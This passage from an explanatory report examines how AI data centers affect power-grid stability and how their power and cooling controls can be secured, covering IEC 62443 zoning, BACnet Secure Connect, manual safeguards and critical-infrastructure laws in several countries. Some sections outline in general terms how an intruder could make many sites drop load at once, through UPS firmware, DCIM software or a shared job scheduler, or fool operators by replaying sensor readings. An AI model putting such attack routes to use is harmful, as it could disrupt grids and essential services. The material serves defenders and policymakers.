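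When the load returns, frequency and voltage fall instead of rising, and generators have to increase their output. The data centers may temporarily draw more power than before while batteries recharge and cooling equipment catches up. Reconnection caused no significant trouble in 2024, but NERC recommends agreements that limit how fast large sites may reconnect. Some grid operators already set such limits. Song and colleagues report a maximum of 10 megawatts per minute in Alberta, Canada, and up to 60 in Denmark. Under the Alberta limit, a 100-megawatt site would need ten minutes to reach full load.

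Rhythmic swings in demand can cause harm even if average demand doesn't change. Generators in different parts of a grid naturally swing slightly against one another, a little like weights connected by springs. If a large load rises and falls in time with one of these movements, the movement grows with each cycle. A swing too small to matter as a single loss of load can then produce large flows of power back and forth between regions. Reserves are a poor defense because the harm comes from the timing of the swings rather than a shortage of power.

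AI training already produces swings in power demand, because the accelerators switch together between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. Song and colleagues describe the resulting changes in demand as rapid and correlated. Batteries or other storage in the power path can absorb part of each swing before it reaches the grid.

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that computing loads have caused significant oscillations that develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. These loads include cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers as well as AI sites, so the report doesn't isolate the effect of AI training.

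### How an attacker might move many sites together

In principle, an intruder could reproduce these disturbances through software that many data centers share. The intruder could use a UPS maker's update service to send hostile firmware to many customers, an extension of the scenario Armis described for TLStorm, or use DCIM software that controls several sites to turn off equipment at all of them. Both routes depend on flaws or stolen passwords like those found in UPS cards and DCIM platforms.

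Someone who controlled a job scheduler, the software that assigns computing work to machines, could lower and raise a data center's power demand by pausing and restarting training jobs, without touching the OT. Pausing jobs wouldn't cut demand as much as disconnecting the site, since idle servers and cooling equipment still draw power. But a company that trains models across several sites might manage them all with one scheduler, and stopping and starting jobs is part of its normal function.

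An attack through the UPS could be hard to notice from inside the building. When a UPS switches to battery and the generators start, the computers keep running, and Savalia writes that the data center's logs record the event as a success. Staff might not realize that their site was part of a regional disturbance until the grid operator called.

There is no public evidence that an attacker has disturbed a grid this way. The accidents in Virginia show how a grid responds when many data centers disconnect at once, but not that anyone could deliberately make them all do so.

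### Simulations with household appliances

Researchers were studying attacks on the grid through its customers before the AI boom. In a load-changing attack, the attacker takes over many high-power devices and switches them at the same time, without breaking into the utility. *Modelling Load-Changing Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arnaboldi, Czekster and colleagues, 2019) summarizes two earlier simulations. In 2017, Dabrowski and colleagues found that a network of hijacked devices could unbalance supply and demand, and estimated how many devices an attacker would need to disrupt a country's grid. In 2018, Soltan and colleagues simulated outages caused by high-power appliances connected to the internet.

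Arnaboldi and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls many appliances, such as water heaters and air conditioners. Their probability model covers a small theoretical grid with hydroelectric, gas and nuclear plants, and uses scaled-down British hourly demand. They found that an attack's effect depends on its timing, partly because an attacker can't turn on a heater that is already running. The effect also depends on the type of plant supplying the power. Gas plants adjust quickly and are more resilient, while a nuclear plant may take a very long time to recover.

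These results don't transfer directly to data centers. Because a training site already runs near full power, an attacker could reduce its demand at almost any hour but could raise it very little unless it had already dropped. To match the 1,500 megawatts lost in 2024, an attacker would need to control about 330,000 water heaters of 4.5 kilowatts each, but only 30 data centers of 50 megawatts each. However, data centers, unlike most water heaters, have engineers and security staff.

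### Would the grid withstand an attack?

The grid coped with the loss of 3,800 megawatts, so there is good reason to doubt that an attack on a few data centers would cause a widespread blackout. The safety margin may shrink as the sites grow. PJM forecasts up to 30,000 megawatts of additional large computing load by 2030, three times what it serves now. The load is also concentrated, and reserves elsewhere on the grid can steady the frequency but do little to support the voltage in one county. Dominion puts the maximum demand of the data centers in Loudoun County alone at about 4,250 megawatts.

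Differences in equipment should also make a coordinated attack harder. Malicious firmware for one maker's UPS wouldn't run on another's, and NERC found that data centers responded to the 2024 dips in several ways, depending on the type of UPS and the settings that suppliers and owners had chosen. Diesel rotary units, for example, start an engine after a dip and usually stay off the grid until someone switches them back.

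Savalia's account of the industry weakens this objection. He writes that companies copied the same reference designs from campus to campus, and that "correlated design produced correlated tripping." But similar designs don't give an attacker access. In Virginia, the power lines carried the same voltage dip to every site, whereas an intruder would have to reach each operator's network or find a supplier connected to many of them. So diversity is a better defense against a deliberate command than against a fault on the grid. It would give less protection if a few companies with standardized sites accounted for most of the load in one area.

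Operators can also limit what software can do. Storage at the site can smooth rapid changes in demand, and a separate controller can make the load return gradually, whatever the scheduler orders. Grid operators can tell sites to wait before reconnecting. These limits work best against swings in demand and sudden returns of load. An instruction from a control room would come too late to prevent a loss that happens in seconds, and a ramp limit that exists only in a contract won't stop an intruder.

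### Rules for staying connected

NERC first responded in September 2025 with an alert that recommended practices for connecting large loads. NERC (2026) later wrote that existing planning studies hadn't predicted the load losses. Replies to the first alert also showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads, so NERC issued a more urgent alert on May 4, 2026.

That alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, including collecting UPS settings from data centers, testing how new sites respond to voltage changes, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with site operators. The companies had to report their progress by August 3 but face no penalty for not carrying out the actions.

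In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to submit its first binding standards for computing loads by the end of the year. NERC expects to propose more in 2027 (FERC, 2026). In October, Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the first standards had passed their final ballot. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

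The most relevant requirement is voltage ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. As of early December 2026, the American rules stood as follows:

| Rule | Sites covered | Requires ride-through? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NERC's first standards | 50 MW or more, connected at 100 kV or above | No, expected in 2027 | With FERC |
| PJM's proposal | 50 MW or more | Yes | With FERC, proposed start January 16, 2027 |
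| Texas rule | 75 MW or more, mostly computing, as first proposed | Yes | In force since August 1, 2026 |

NERC's threshold has risen since May, when its draft covered sites of 20 megawatts or more. The Texas size limit comes from the grid operator's November 2025 proposal, which NERC (2026) includes in a set of conference presentations. PJM would give existing sites a year to comply. Outside the United States, Song and colleagues list ride-through requirements in Alberta, Denmark, the Netherlands and France, but none in Britain or the Tokyo area.

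Compliance could be expensive. Savalia writes that some sites need only new settings, while others need design changes that take years, and some existing equipment can't ride through at all. PJM says its rules would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event. PJM's head of system operations calls the repeated disconnections "unsustainable" in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026).

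These are electrical requirements, separate from the grid's cybersecurity rules. A UPS that rides through every natural fault will still disconnect if an intruder with control of it sends the command. Ride-through could still limit the damage from an attack, because sites the intruder hadn't reached would be less likely to disconnect in a second wave like the one in 2026. Fault recorders would help investigators by showing whether a site disconnected while voltage was normal, when it had no electrical reason to. The UPS settings that planners collect would also be useful to an attacker, so grid companies will have to protect those files.

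## Securing facility controls with IEC 62443 and BACnet Secure Connect

Two technical standards address intrusion directly, unlike the grid's ride-through rules. IEC 62443 covers how to build, install and run industrial control systems securely. BACnet Secure Connect is a version of the BACnet protocol in which devices must prove their identity before exchanging messages.

### Who does what under IEC 62443

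The International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish IEC 62443 as a series of documents. The series began in the process industries, and engineers have since applied it to building automation, according to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the series.

IEC 62443 has separate parts for operators, contractors and manufacturers. Part 2-1 describes the security program an operator needs, and Part 3-2 covers how to assess risks and divide a system into zones. Part 2-4 applies to firms that install or maintain equipment. Manufacturers use Part 4-1 when developing products, Part 4-2 for components such as a PLC and Part 3-3 for complete control systems. All three groups have to do their share, because a manufacturer's fix is useless if nobody installs it, as happened at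 Google's Sydney office.

The technical requirements fall under seven headings, and earlier cases offer an example of a failure under each:

| Requirement | Purpose | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification and authentication | Check who is connecting | Login bypass in Vertiv's UPS cards |
| Use control | Limit what each user can do | UPS software with high privileges on a domain controller |
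| System integrity | Prevent unauthorized changes | Unsigned Smart-UPS firmware |
| Data confidentiality | Keep data from eavesdroppers | Niagara logs sent unencrypted |
| Restricted data flow | Limit traffic between networks | Route from a Polish wind farm to a heating plant |
| Timely response to events | Record and report security events | KNX devices without logs |
| Resource availability | Keep working during an attack | Trane controller that an outsider could crash |

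IEC 62443 also defines four security levels according to the threat each should withstand. Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple methods, few resources, general skills and little motivation. Level 3 assumes sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems. Level 4 assumes the same methods and knowledge, but with extensive resources and strong motivation, so it best fits a state trying to stop a rival's AI project.

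An operator sets a target security level for each zone, buys products capable of meeting it and checks what level the finished installation achieves. A capable product doesn't guarantee a secure site. Some Hitachi controllers in Poland, for example, could check signatures, but the feature was unused. As of June 2025, ISAGCA listed certificates for products, control systems and development processes, while a program to certify whole sites was still in preparation. A data center may therefore advertise IEC 62443 equipment without anyone having checked how its contractors configured it.

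It is hard to say how much IEC 62443 reduces successful attacks. Its security levels are based on judgments about attackers, and no public study seems to compare data centers that follow the standard with similar ones that don't.

### A liquid-cooled hall divided into zones

A zone is a group of equipment with common security needs, and a conduit is a set of communication channels between zones. IEC 62443-3-2 calls for separating control systems from business systems and keeping safety equipment, wireless devices, temporary devices and outside connections apart from the rest.

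Cisco, which sells network equipment, sorts data center OT into areas such as power delivery, generation, cooling and water, and building management. These are a reasonable start, but a single cooling zone would put the main and spare pumps behind the same boundary. Suppose instead that a hall has two groups of CDUs, A and B, and that either group can cool every rack. One possible division is:

| Zone | What may leave | What may enter |
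| --- | --- | --- |
| CDU group A | Readings and alarms | Setpoints from the BMS, within a fixed range |
| CDU group B | Readings and alarms | The same, but nothing from group A |
| Chillers | Readings and alarms | Setpoints from the BMS, within a fixed range |
| UPS and PDUs (one zone per power path) | Readings and alarms | Switching commands only while staff have opened the connection |
| Safety circuits | Alarm status | Nothing from any network |
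| BMS and DCIM | Permitted setpoints, and copies of readings for the business network | Staff logins through an intermediate computer |
| Contractor access | A recorded session with one machine | Connections that staff have approved |
| Accelerators | Chip temperatures for facilities staff | Leak alarms, with a second sensor to confirm them before a power-off |

The firewall in front of each CDU group has to inspect the content of messages as well as their origin, because a setpoint change and a command to stop a pump can come from the same BMS computer and use the same protocol.

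An intruder who took over the BMS could still raise the setpoints of both groups to the top of the range. If the normal setpoint is 40 °C and the limit is 45 °C, the hall loses five degrees of margin. In the earlier example of 100 kilograms of water serving a 118-kilowatt rack, that shortens the thermal ride-through after a loss of heat rejection by about 18 seconds. But the pumps would keep running, and the intruder would have to break into both CDU groups to stop the flow.

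This arrangement slows some work, because staff may have to walk to a CDU to stop a pump for maintenance. It also depends on careful upkeep, because a temporary firewall exception that someone forgets to remove can reconnect two zones.

A firewall at a zone boundary could cause an outage if it failed and blocked all traffic. Part 3-3 therefore requires essential functions to continue when a zone is cut off. In this hall, each CDU would have to hold its temperature without the BMS. The standard also requires safety functions to work even when traffic floods the control network.

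### How BACnet Secure Connect works

BACnet devices on an ordinary IP network find one another by broadcasting messages to every device nearby, without checking who is listening or replying. Secure Connect was added to BACnet in 2019, according to BACnet International's *A Protocol for the Planet*.

*How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC* (2026) describes how devices authenticate each other. Each device has a secret private key and a certificate that links the matching public key to the device's identity. A certificate authority, ideally run by the building's owner, signs the network's certificates. When two devices connect, each checks the signature on the other's certificate and confirms that the other holds the matching private key. They then encrypt their messages with TLS.

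Most devices connect only to a central hub, which relays their messages. To reach every device, a controller sends one message to the hub, which distributes it over the encrypted connections. Someone who taps the cable can't read the messages, and plugging a laptop into the plant network isn't enough to send commands.

The hub becomes an important target because each encrypted connection ends there. An intruder who controlled it could read the traffic and probably alter it. The hub is also a potential single point of failure. *BACnet SC vs BACnet/IP*, a guide from the BACnet software vendor Chipkin, explains that devices can switch to a backup hub, but only if the owner has specified and tested one. If both hubs failed, staff would lose central supervision and have to rely on local controllers.

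### What a valid certificate doesn't prevent

A certificate shows which device sent a command, but not whether the command is safe or who is using the device. If an intruder logs in to the BMS with an engineer's stolen password, the BMS sends the intruder's harmful commands with a valid certificate. In the original version of Secure Connect, any device on the secure network could also send commands to any other, so a compromised lighting controller might be able to stop a chiller.

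ASHRAE, which maintains the BACnet standard, added permissions in an addendum (ASHRAE, 2024). Under the wording in its later corrections (ASHRAE, 2025), a protected operation requires an authenticated sender and a policy that allows that sender to perform it. An owner could use this to stop the lighting controller from commanding the chiller. However, Chipkin's *BACnet AuthRequest Service* notes that most BACnet operations don't require such permission. The owner would also have to let the BMS change setpoints, so an attacker with the stolen login could still change them.

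Older controllers usually can't use Secure Connect. A router can link them to the secure network, but messages on their side of the router remain unencrypted, and anyone who gets onto that side can still send commands. Secure Connect's protection also depends on sound software, as the TLS flaws in the Smart-UPS showed.

BACnet Secure Connect would have made little difference in most of the documented break-ins. The 2012 Niagara intruders used a web login and a backdoor, and the KNX lockouts involved a different protocol. FrostyGoop exploited a lack of authentication, but in Modbus, which Secure Connect doesn't protect. In Claroty's data center sample, 83 percent of OT devices use Modbus, including much of the power equipment. A secure version of Modbus exists, but few operators seem to use it.

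Independent tests of Secure Connect are scarce. Marek, Oberli and colleagues (2025), in *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation*, write that no earlier literature dealt specifically with secure building protocols. Their laboratory in Lucerne has 27 BACnet devices in six model sites, one of which uses Secure Connect. In February 2025, security experts attacked the equipment and found built-in passwords, a way to run system commands through a web page, and devices that crashed when sent malformed BACnet messages. The paper doesn't identify the affected products, so it is unclear whether the site with Secure Connect did any better.

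### Adoption and the cost of certificates

Albireo Energy's *Why BACnet SC Is Becoming the Standard for Secure Building Automation* (2026) reports that US defense projects have started to ask for Secure Connect. Albireo installs such systems, so it has an interest in describing the trend as strong. It suggests that buyers also require IEC 62443 level 2 for internet-connected supervisory devices. Level 2 is probably too low for an AI data center that expects state attackers.

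Chipkin writes that support for BACnet Secure Connect is concentrated in supervisory and large plant equipment, while most small room controllers lack it. This suits a data center better than an office, since chillers matter more there than room thermostats. But neither company says how many data centers use the protocol.

Certificates expire and must be replaced. Veridify, which sells software for automating this, describes a site with more than 300 devices where installing the certificates took three to four days. The owner chose certificates that last ten years to avoid paying for frequent renewals. Yearly replacement at the same pace would take 30 to 40 days of work over a decade. Ten-year certificates still keep out devices without a certificate, so Veridify exaggerates when it says they are not much better than no security. However, a stolen key could remain useful for years.

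Canceling a stolen key before its certificate expires is also laborious, because the protocol doesn't require devices to check whether a certificate has been revoked, and few building products can. *How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC* recommends replacing the authority's certificate on the network and issuing new certificates to every remaining device.

Staff can lose contact with a working chiller if they miss a certificate renewal, or if a controller's clock is wrong and the device can't correctly check whether a certificate is still valid. A power failure might reset some clocks, cutting off contact just as staff are trying to restore cooling. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping clocks accurate and by giving the certificates on main and spare equipment different expiry dates.

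Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports similar concerns from CISA's interviews with water, transport, chemical, energy and food companies. Operators said that upgrading a component for secure communication could cost as much as the original, and they worried that an expired certificate would block safety messages. CISA did not interview data center operators, who may find certificates easier to manage because they usually have more IT staff.

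CISA recommends signing OT messages widely and encrypting them only where secrecy matters. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it, but leaves the content readable. BACnet Secure Connect encrypts every message, which protects passwords and plant data but makes it harder for staff and monitoring tools to spot a harmful command on the network.

### Safeguards outside the network

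Hardwired limits still work when an intruder has a valid certificate and password, but engineers have to choose the safe state for each machine. A generator that runs too fast should stop, while a coolant pump should keep running. A pump drive could have a minimum speed that staff can lower only with a switch on the cabinet, and a spring could open a valve when its control signal is lost. Too much cooling wastes energy and can cause condensation, but it leaves staff more time to respond than a loss of flow. Hardwired parts can also fail or be set incorrectly, so they need regular tests.

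One-way data links can serve suppliers who need only readings, and they can also separate the BMS from the business network. BetaNews' *Priorities for data center OT security in the cloud era* describes this separation for building and electrical management systems. A one-way link doesn't suit the connection between the BMS and a CDU if the BMS has to change setpoints. Staff also need another way to bring in software updates, and an infected USB drive could carry malware past the link.

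Besides using independent temperature sensors, staff can detect false readings by comparing physically related measurements. At the recommended flow, a rack that gives off 118 kilowatts warms its coolant by nearly 10 °C. If the BMS shows full power, normal flow and a rise of only 4 °C, at least one reading is wrong. An intruder who replayed old readings, as Stuxnet did, might pass this check during a long training run because the load hardly changes. Chip temperatures, or a thermometer on a separate network, could still expose the false readings. The World Economic Forum (2026) recommends monitoring sensor data together with security alerts.

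Buying the two CDU groups from different makers reduces the chance of losing both. Suppose, hypothetically, that each maker's controller has a 10 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If both groups use the same model, the chance of losing both is 10 percent. With two makers and independent flaws, it falls to 1 percent, but the chance of losing at least one group rises to 19 percent. This is worthwhile when either group alone can cool the hall. The benefit shrinks if both products contain the same software library or take commands from the same BMS. The operator also has to stock more spare parts and train staff on two systems.

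Manual operation needs practice. The World Economic Forum suggests planned, periodic runs on backup power. For cooling, staff could disconnect the building management system from one group of coolant distribution units while the other group carries the load, then time how long they take to get the disconnected group running by hand. Cold plates can overheat within seconds of losing flow, so a well-drilled team would shorten an outage but rarely prevent one. Practicing on one group at a time matters because manual work can go wrong, as it did in the CyrusOne accident in Illinois.

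There are no public data on how many attacks these safeguards would prevent, but staff can easily test the safeguards by sending a pump a stop command and checking whether it keeps running.

### Official guidance for AI data centers

Most new official guidance for AI data centers concerns the computers. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026. The draft covers access, computing, storage and management, but leaves the OT that runs power and cooling to a related initiative.

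That work seems to be at an early stage. The agenda for a workshop on AI data center security, published by NIST (2026), includes a session on facility OT, construction and power, and talks on a proposed security framework and RAND's "SL3" standard. SL3 belongs to the research organization RAND's own scale of security levels for AI developers and is not the same as level 3 of IEC 62443.

Operators can use more general advice in the meantime. In April, CISA (2026) and other US agencies published a guide to applying "zero trust" to OT, which means not trusting a user or device just because it is already on the network. NIST is also revising its main OT security guide and asked for suggestions in January (*Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommends adapting NIST's strictest general set of controls until an AI-specific standard exists.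 It adds that OT becomes more important when the expected attacker is a state.

Some large operators recognized the problem before the AI building boom. The Open Compute Project, through which companies share data center designs, set up a group on facility OT security led by Facebook and Google employees. The group planned work on secure communications, monitoring and security during construction, which its members presented at an industry event in March 2021, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Panel* (2021).

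## Critical infrastructure law and duties for facility controls

Standards such as IEC 62443 bind a data center operator only when a law, regulator or contract requires them. Many of the security laws operators already face concern information. Bloomberg Government counts more than 50 state breach-notification laws in the United States that could require an operator to disclose an incident. These laws generally apply when personal data leaks, so they wouldn't cover an intruder who stopped the chillers without copying data. Critical infrastructure laws require operators to keep a service running, so they also cover the power and cooling controls that the service depends on.

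Five jurisdictions have adopted or proposed laws that include such duties. The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. The European Union adopted its second Network and Information Security directive (NIS2) in 2022, and member states apply it through national laws. In the United States, CISA is writing a reporting rule under the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Australia extended its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to data storage and processing in 2021. Singapore passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026.

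The British figures below come from the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* as introduced (UK Parliament, 2025), and the Singaporean figures come from *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026).

| Law and status | Who is covered | Does it mention control systems? | First report due | Who checks | Highest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
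| UK Bill, still in Parliament | Sites of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW if they serve only their owner | In official guidance | 24 hours | Ofcom, the communications regulator | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| EU's NIS2, in force through national laws | Medium and large providers of data center services | Only by implication | 24 hours | National authorities | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
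| US rule under CIRCIA, not final in September 2026 | Companies in 16 sectors, on criteria CISA has yet to settle | Yes, including PLCs | 72 hours | No inspections, but CISA can demand information | No fixed fine for failing to report |
| Australia's Act, in force | Commercial services for governments or critical infrastructure operators | Yes, in the rules on risk programs | 12 hours for the most serious incidents | Department of Home Affairs | More than A$300,000 for a company without a risk program |
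| Singapore's Bill, passed | Sites of 10 MW or more | Details to come | Details to come | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore |

### Britain's designation and its Bill

The UK government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, as a sub-sector of communications, according to a minister's statement in Parallel Parliament (2025). This status gave operators no new legal duties. *Data centres*, a UK government policy paper updated in March 2026, states that there are still "no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience".

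The Bill would create such requirements, but it wasn't law in early December 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24 and that the Lords would return to the Bill on December 7. Even after it passes, the data center duties will start only when ministers make further regulations. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says the government will consult on these first, then give operators time to adjust.

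The Bill treats electricity supply, cooling, ventilation and fire control as part of a data center's supporting infrastructure. Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the network and information systems that their service relies on. The government's summary includes control systems among these, such as a water company's pump controls, so a BMS or a CDU controller would almost certainly qualify. The Bill doesn't specify how much protection is enough, so it doesn't require operators to put main and spare pumps in separate zones, for instance. A code of practice is supposed to guide those judgments. Ofcom could enter a site, examine its equipment and interview staff.

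Operators would have to send a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty would cover any incident that significantly affects the continuity of the service, whatever its cause. This is useful because staff often mistake attacks for faults, as they first did at the Polish heat and power plant. An operator who did so would still have to report the outage, and the regulator might notice similar outages elsewhere.

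The Bill also covers incidents that "could have had" a significant effect, such as an intruder found in the BMS before changing anything. In August, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those words, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). That would reduce the number of reports, but it could also hide near misses from which other operators would learn what intruders are trying.

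Contractors are harder to cover. The Bill regulates companies that manage customers' IT systems through a remote or on-site connection, but a firm that maintains chillers may not fit that description. The Bill would still let regulators designate the firm as a critical supplier if its failure could disrupt an essential service. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that the government has also considered stopping essential services from buying from risky vendors.

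The Bill also covers load controllers, which are companies that can remotely control at least 300 megawatts of devices such as car chargers, heat pumps and batteries, but not servers. A company whose job scheduler could move 300 megawatts of computing load would therefore have no duties as a load controller, although its data centers would still be regulated as data centers.

### The European Union and Germany

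NIS2 defines a data center service to include the facilities for power distribution and environmental control. Its security duties cover computer systems and their physical environment. Its definition of a network and information system includes any device that processes digital data automatically, which describes a PLC, though the directive doesn't use the term OT.

A 2024 EU regulation requires data center providers to monitor electricity and other utilities and to protect their systems against utility failures. Providers must report any complete outage of a data center and any reduction in availability that lasts more than an hour. Under NIS2, they must follow the early warning with a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

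The directive generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both annual turnover and assets. Staff numbers are a poor measure of a data center's importance. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), reports that a planned £10 billion campus in northern England with up to ten data centers would directly create only 400 permanent jobs. The financial test should still bring most operators of that size under the directive.

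The EU adopted the Critical Entities Resilience directive alongside NIS2 to cover hazards such as sabotage, natural disasters and terrorism. The directive lists data center providers among the organizations that governments may identify as critical, but exempts digital infrastructure from its main duties, including incident reporting, because NIS2 already covers that sector. A data center identified as critical becomes an "essential entity" under NIS2 whatever its size, which means stricter supervision. Member states can add resilience duties of their own.

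Germany's law implementing NIS2 took effect in December 2025, more than a year after the EU's deadline. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) supervises compliance. Operators of critical facilities have extra duties, including running systems that detect attacks and giving the BSI evidence of compliance every three years. When the law took effect, a data center that houses customers' equipment counted as a critical facility if its contracted capacity was at least 3.5 megawatts.

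### The United States has no data center sector

The US government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and data centers aren't one of them. Their operators belong mainly to the information technology and communications sectors. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that data center owners largely set their own security requirements, and that the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new ones. CISA had planned to study how a data center failure could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown halted the work.

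CIRCIA requires companies to report cyber incidents but not to protect against them. Companies would have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). May 2026 passed without a final rule. Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure* explains that the duty will apply to "covered entities" in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and that CISA has to define that term.

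The statute's definition of an information system explicitly includes industrial control systems and PLCs, so an attack on a cooling plant could clearly count. If a company doesn't report, CISA can request the information, then issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it. These powers help CISA learn about an attack it already suspects, but they don't let it check beforehand whether an intruder could control a coolant pump.

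The grid's cybersecurity standards require protective measures only from companies that NERC registers as owners or operators of the power system. They don't cover a data center that only buys electricity. A developer that builds a large power plant and sells electricity to the grid could have to follow the standards for that plant, but wouldn't have to follow them for the UPS units and chillers in the adjacent data center.

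### Australia and Singapore

Australia's rules cover OT more explicitly than Britain's or the EU's. They require operators of critical data storage and processing assets to keep a written risk management program, and the risks they list include interference with essential OT and remote access to control systems. The program must also address staff, suppliers and physical hazards. Operators must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects the asset's availability, and within 72 hours if it is less serious. Lee reports that Australia is also working on legislation specifically for data centers.

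In Singapore, about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need a license. License holders will have to protect their sites against physical and cyber threats, and plan how to keep operating or recover after fires, floods, power cuts and configuration errors. Requiring both makes sense because accidents have stopped far more data centers than intruders have. The authorities are still writing the detailed requirements, so it isn't clear how specifically the rules will cover operational technology (OT). A separate license for sites of 3 megawatts or more covers energy efficiency.

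### A training site with no outside customers

If an AI developer owns a data center and uses it only to train its own models, the British Bill would treat it as an "enterprise" site, because its sole purpose is to provide IT services for its owner's business. The threshold for enterprise sites is 10 megawatts, or about 74 racks of GB300 accelerators at the power Lenovo lists. Any large training site would exceed that many times over. If the developer also used the site to answer customers' requests, the 1-megawatt threshold would probably apply instead, and the Bill would still cover the site. The Bill exempts sites run by the intelligence agencies, and commercial services for the government to the extent that they handle secret or top secret material.

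NIS2's recitals, which guide how courts read the directive, exclude in-house data centers that a company runs for its own purposes from the definition of a data center service. But a developer that runs its own training site might still have duties there if NIS2 covers the developer for another reason, such as selling cloud computing. A covered company must protect the systems it uses for its own operations as well as those behind its services, and a training site's cooling controls arguably belong to its operations. If the developer puts the site in a separate subsidiary, it is less clear that the in-house exclusion applies, because the subsidiary then provides a service to another company.

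According to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026), CISA's proposal in the United States would require a covered company to report any incident that meets the criteria, even if the affected systems aren't themselves critical infrastructure. If CISA decides that a large AI developer is covered, the developer would therefore have to report an attack on its private training site that meets the criteria.

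Whether a data center counts as critical infrastructure in Australia depends on its customers. The definition covers commercial services to governments and services that handle important data for other critical infrastructure operators. A private AI training site fits neither description, and a data center rented entirely to an AI developer might not either. The responsible minister can still declare an individual site critical, without announcing it publicly.

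Lee describes Singapore's 10-megawatt threshold in terms of electrical power and doesn't mention customers. By that description, a private site that meets the threshold would need a license, though the minister who presented the Bill justified it by the number of digital services that share one data center.

Most of these gaps exist because lawmakers wrote the definitions to protect people who depend on a service, and nobody outside an AI company depends on its training runs from day to day. A state that wanted to delay a rival's AI project would choose its target for other reasons, so the site it most wanted to stop could be one that the Australian and EU definitions leave out.

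In August, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to the Bill that would let ministers take powers to order data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. Operators of sites used to train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed to comply and practice using it. If that equipment included a networked switch, an intruder could use it to cause the kind of outage that the rest of the Bill is meant to prevent. A secure telephone line to staff who cut the power by hand would be slower but carry less risk.

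### The case for designation and the case against

Supporters of regulation mainly argue that many organizations depend on the same data centers. The British government cites an NHS trust that lost most of its clinical IT systems at three hospitals when two data centers failed in the July 2022 heatwave. The government also says ten operators earn 80 percent of the British industry's revenue. In the United States, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the resilience of data centers deserves as much attention as their construction.

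For facility controls in particular, information sharing is a stronger argument for incident reporting. Operators rarely publish details of cooling and power failures, and outsiders cannot check accounts like Weiss's of the damaged chiller motors. The British Bill would let authorities pass information from one operator's report to others. If several operators lost the same model of controller in the same week, a regulator could notice a pattern that no single operator could see.

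Critics object to the cost and scope. The British government estimates that the whole Bill, which covers several industries, will cost less than £150 million a year, and that data center outages cost the industry billions. These figures can't show that the Bill is worthwhile without an estimate of how many outages it would prevent. Every member of Singapore's parliament supported its Bill, though two asked whether stricter rules would drive investment to neighboring countries.

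In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026), one member objected that capacity isn't the same as importance. A large backup site may matter less than a small one that many services rely on. The minister replied that regulators could designate a small but important data center as a critical supplier. Kidron later proposed letting Ofcom directly add sites below the size threshold. Power is a reasonable measure for AI training because it roughly tracks how much computing a site can do.

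American companies worry most about duplication and excessive reporting. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* lists their complaints that CISA's proposal would cover too many companies, bring in too many reports of minor incidents and overlap with other federal rules. They also objected to handing over sensitive information. That concern applies especially to facility controls, because a detailed report could describe how a site's power and cooling are arranged, and the regulator would hold such reports from many sites.

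The opposition's spokesperson in the British debate raised the most serious objection, that regulators have barely enforced the existing rules. He argued that if operators can't or won't comply with new rules, the law will give a false sense of security. He also doubted that Ofcom could recruit enough specialists. An operator could satisfy an inspector who only reads documents by producing a network diagram, but testing the pumps and manual operation would reveal much more. The British Bill gives Ofcom the power to visit, but whether Ofcom does these tests will depend on its budget, its staff and the code of practice.
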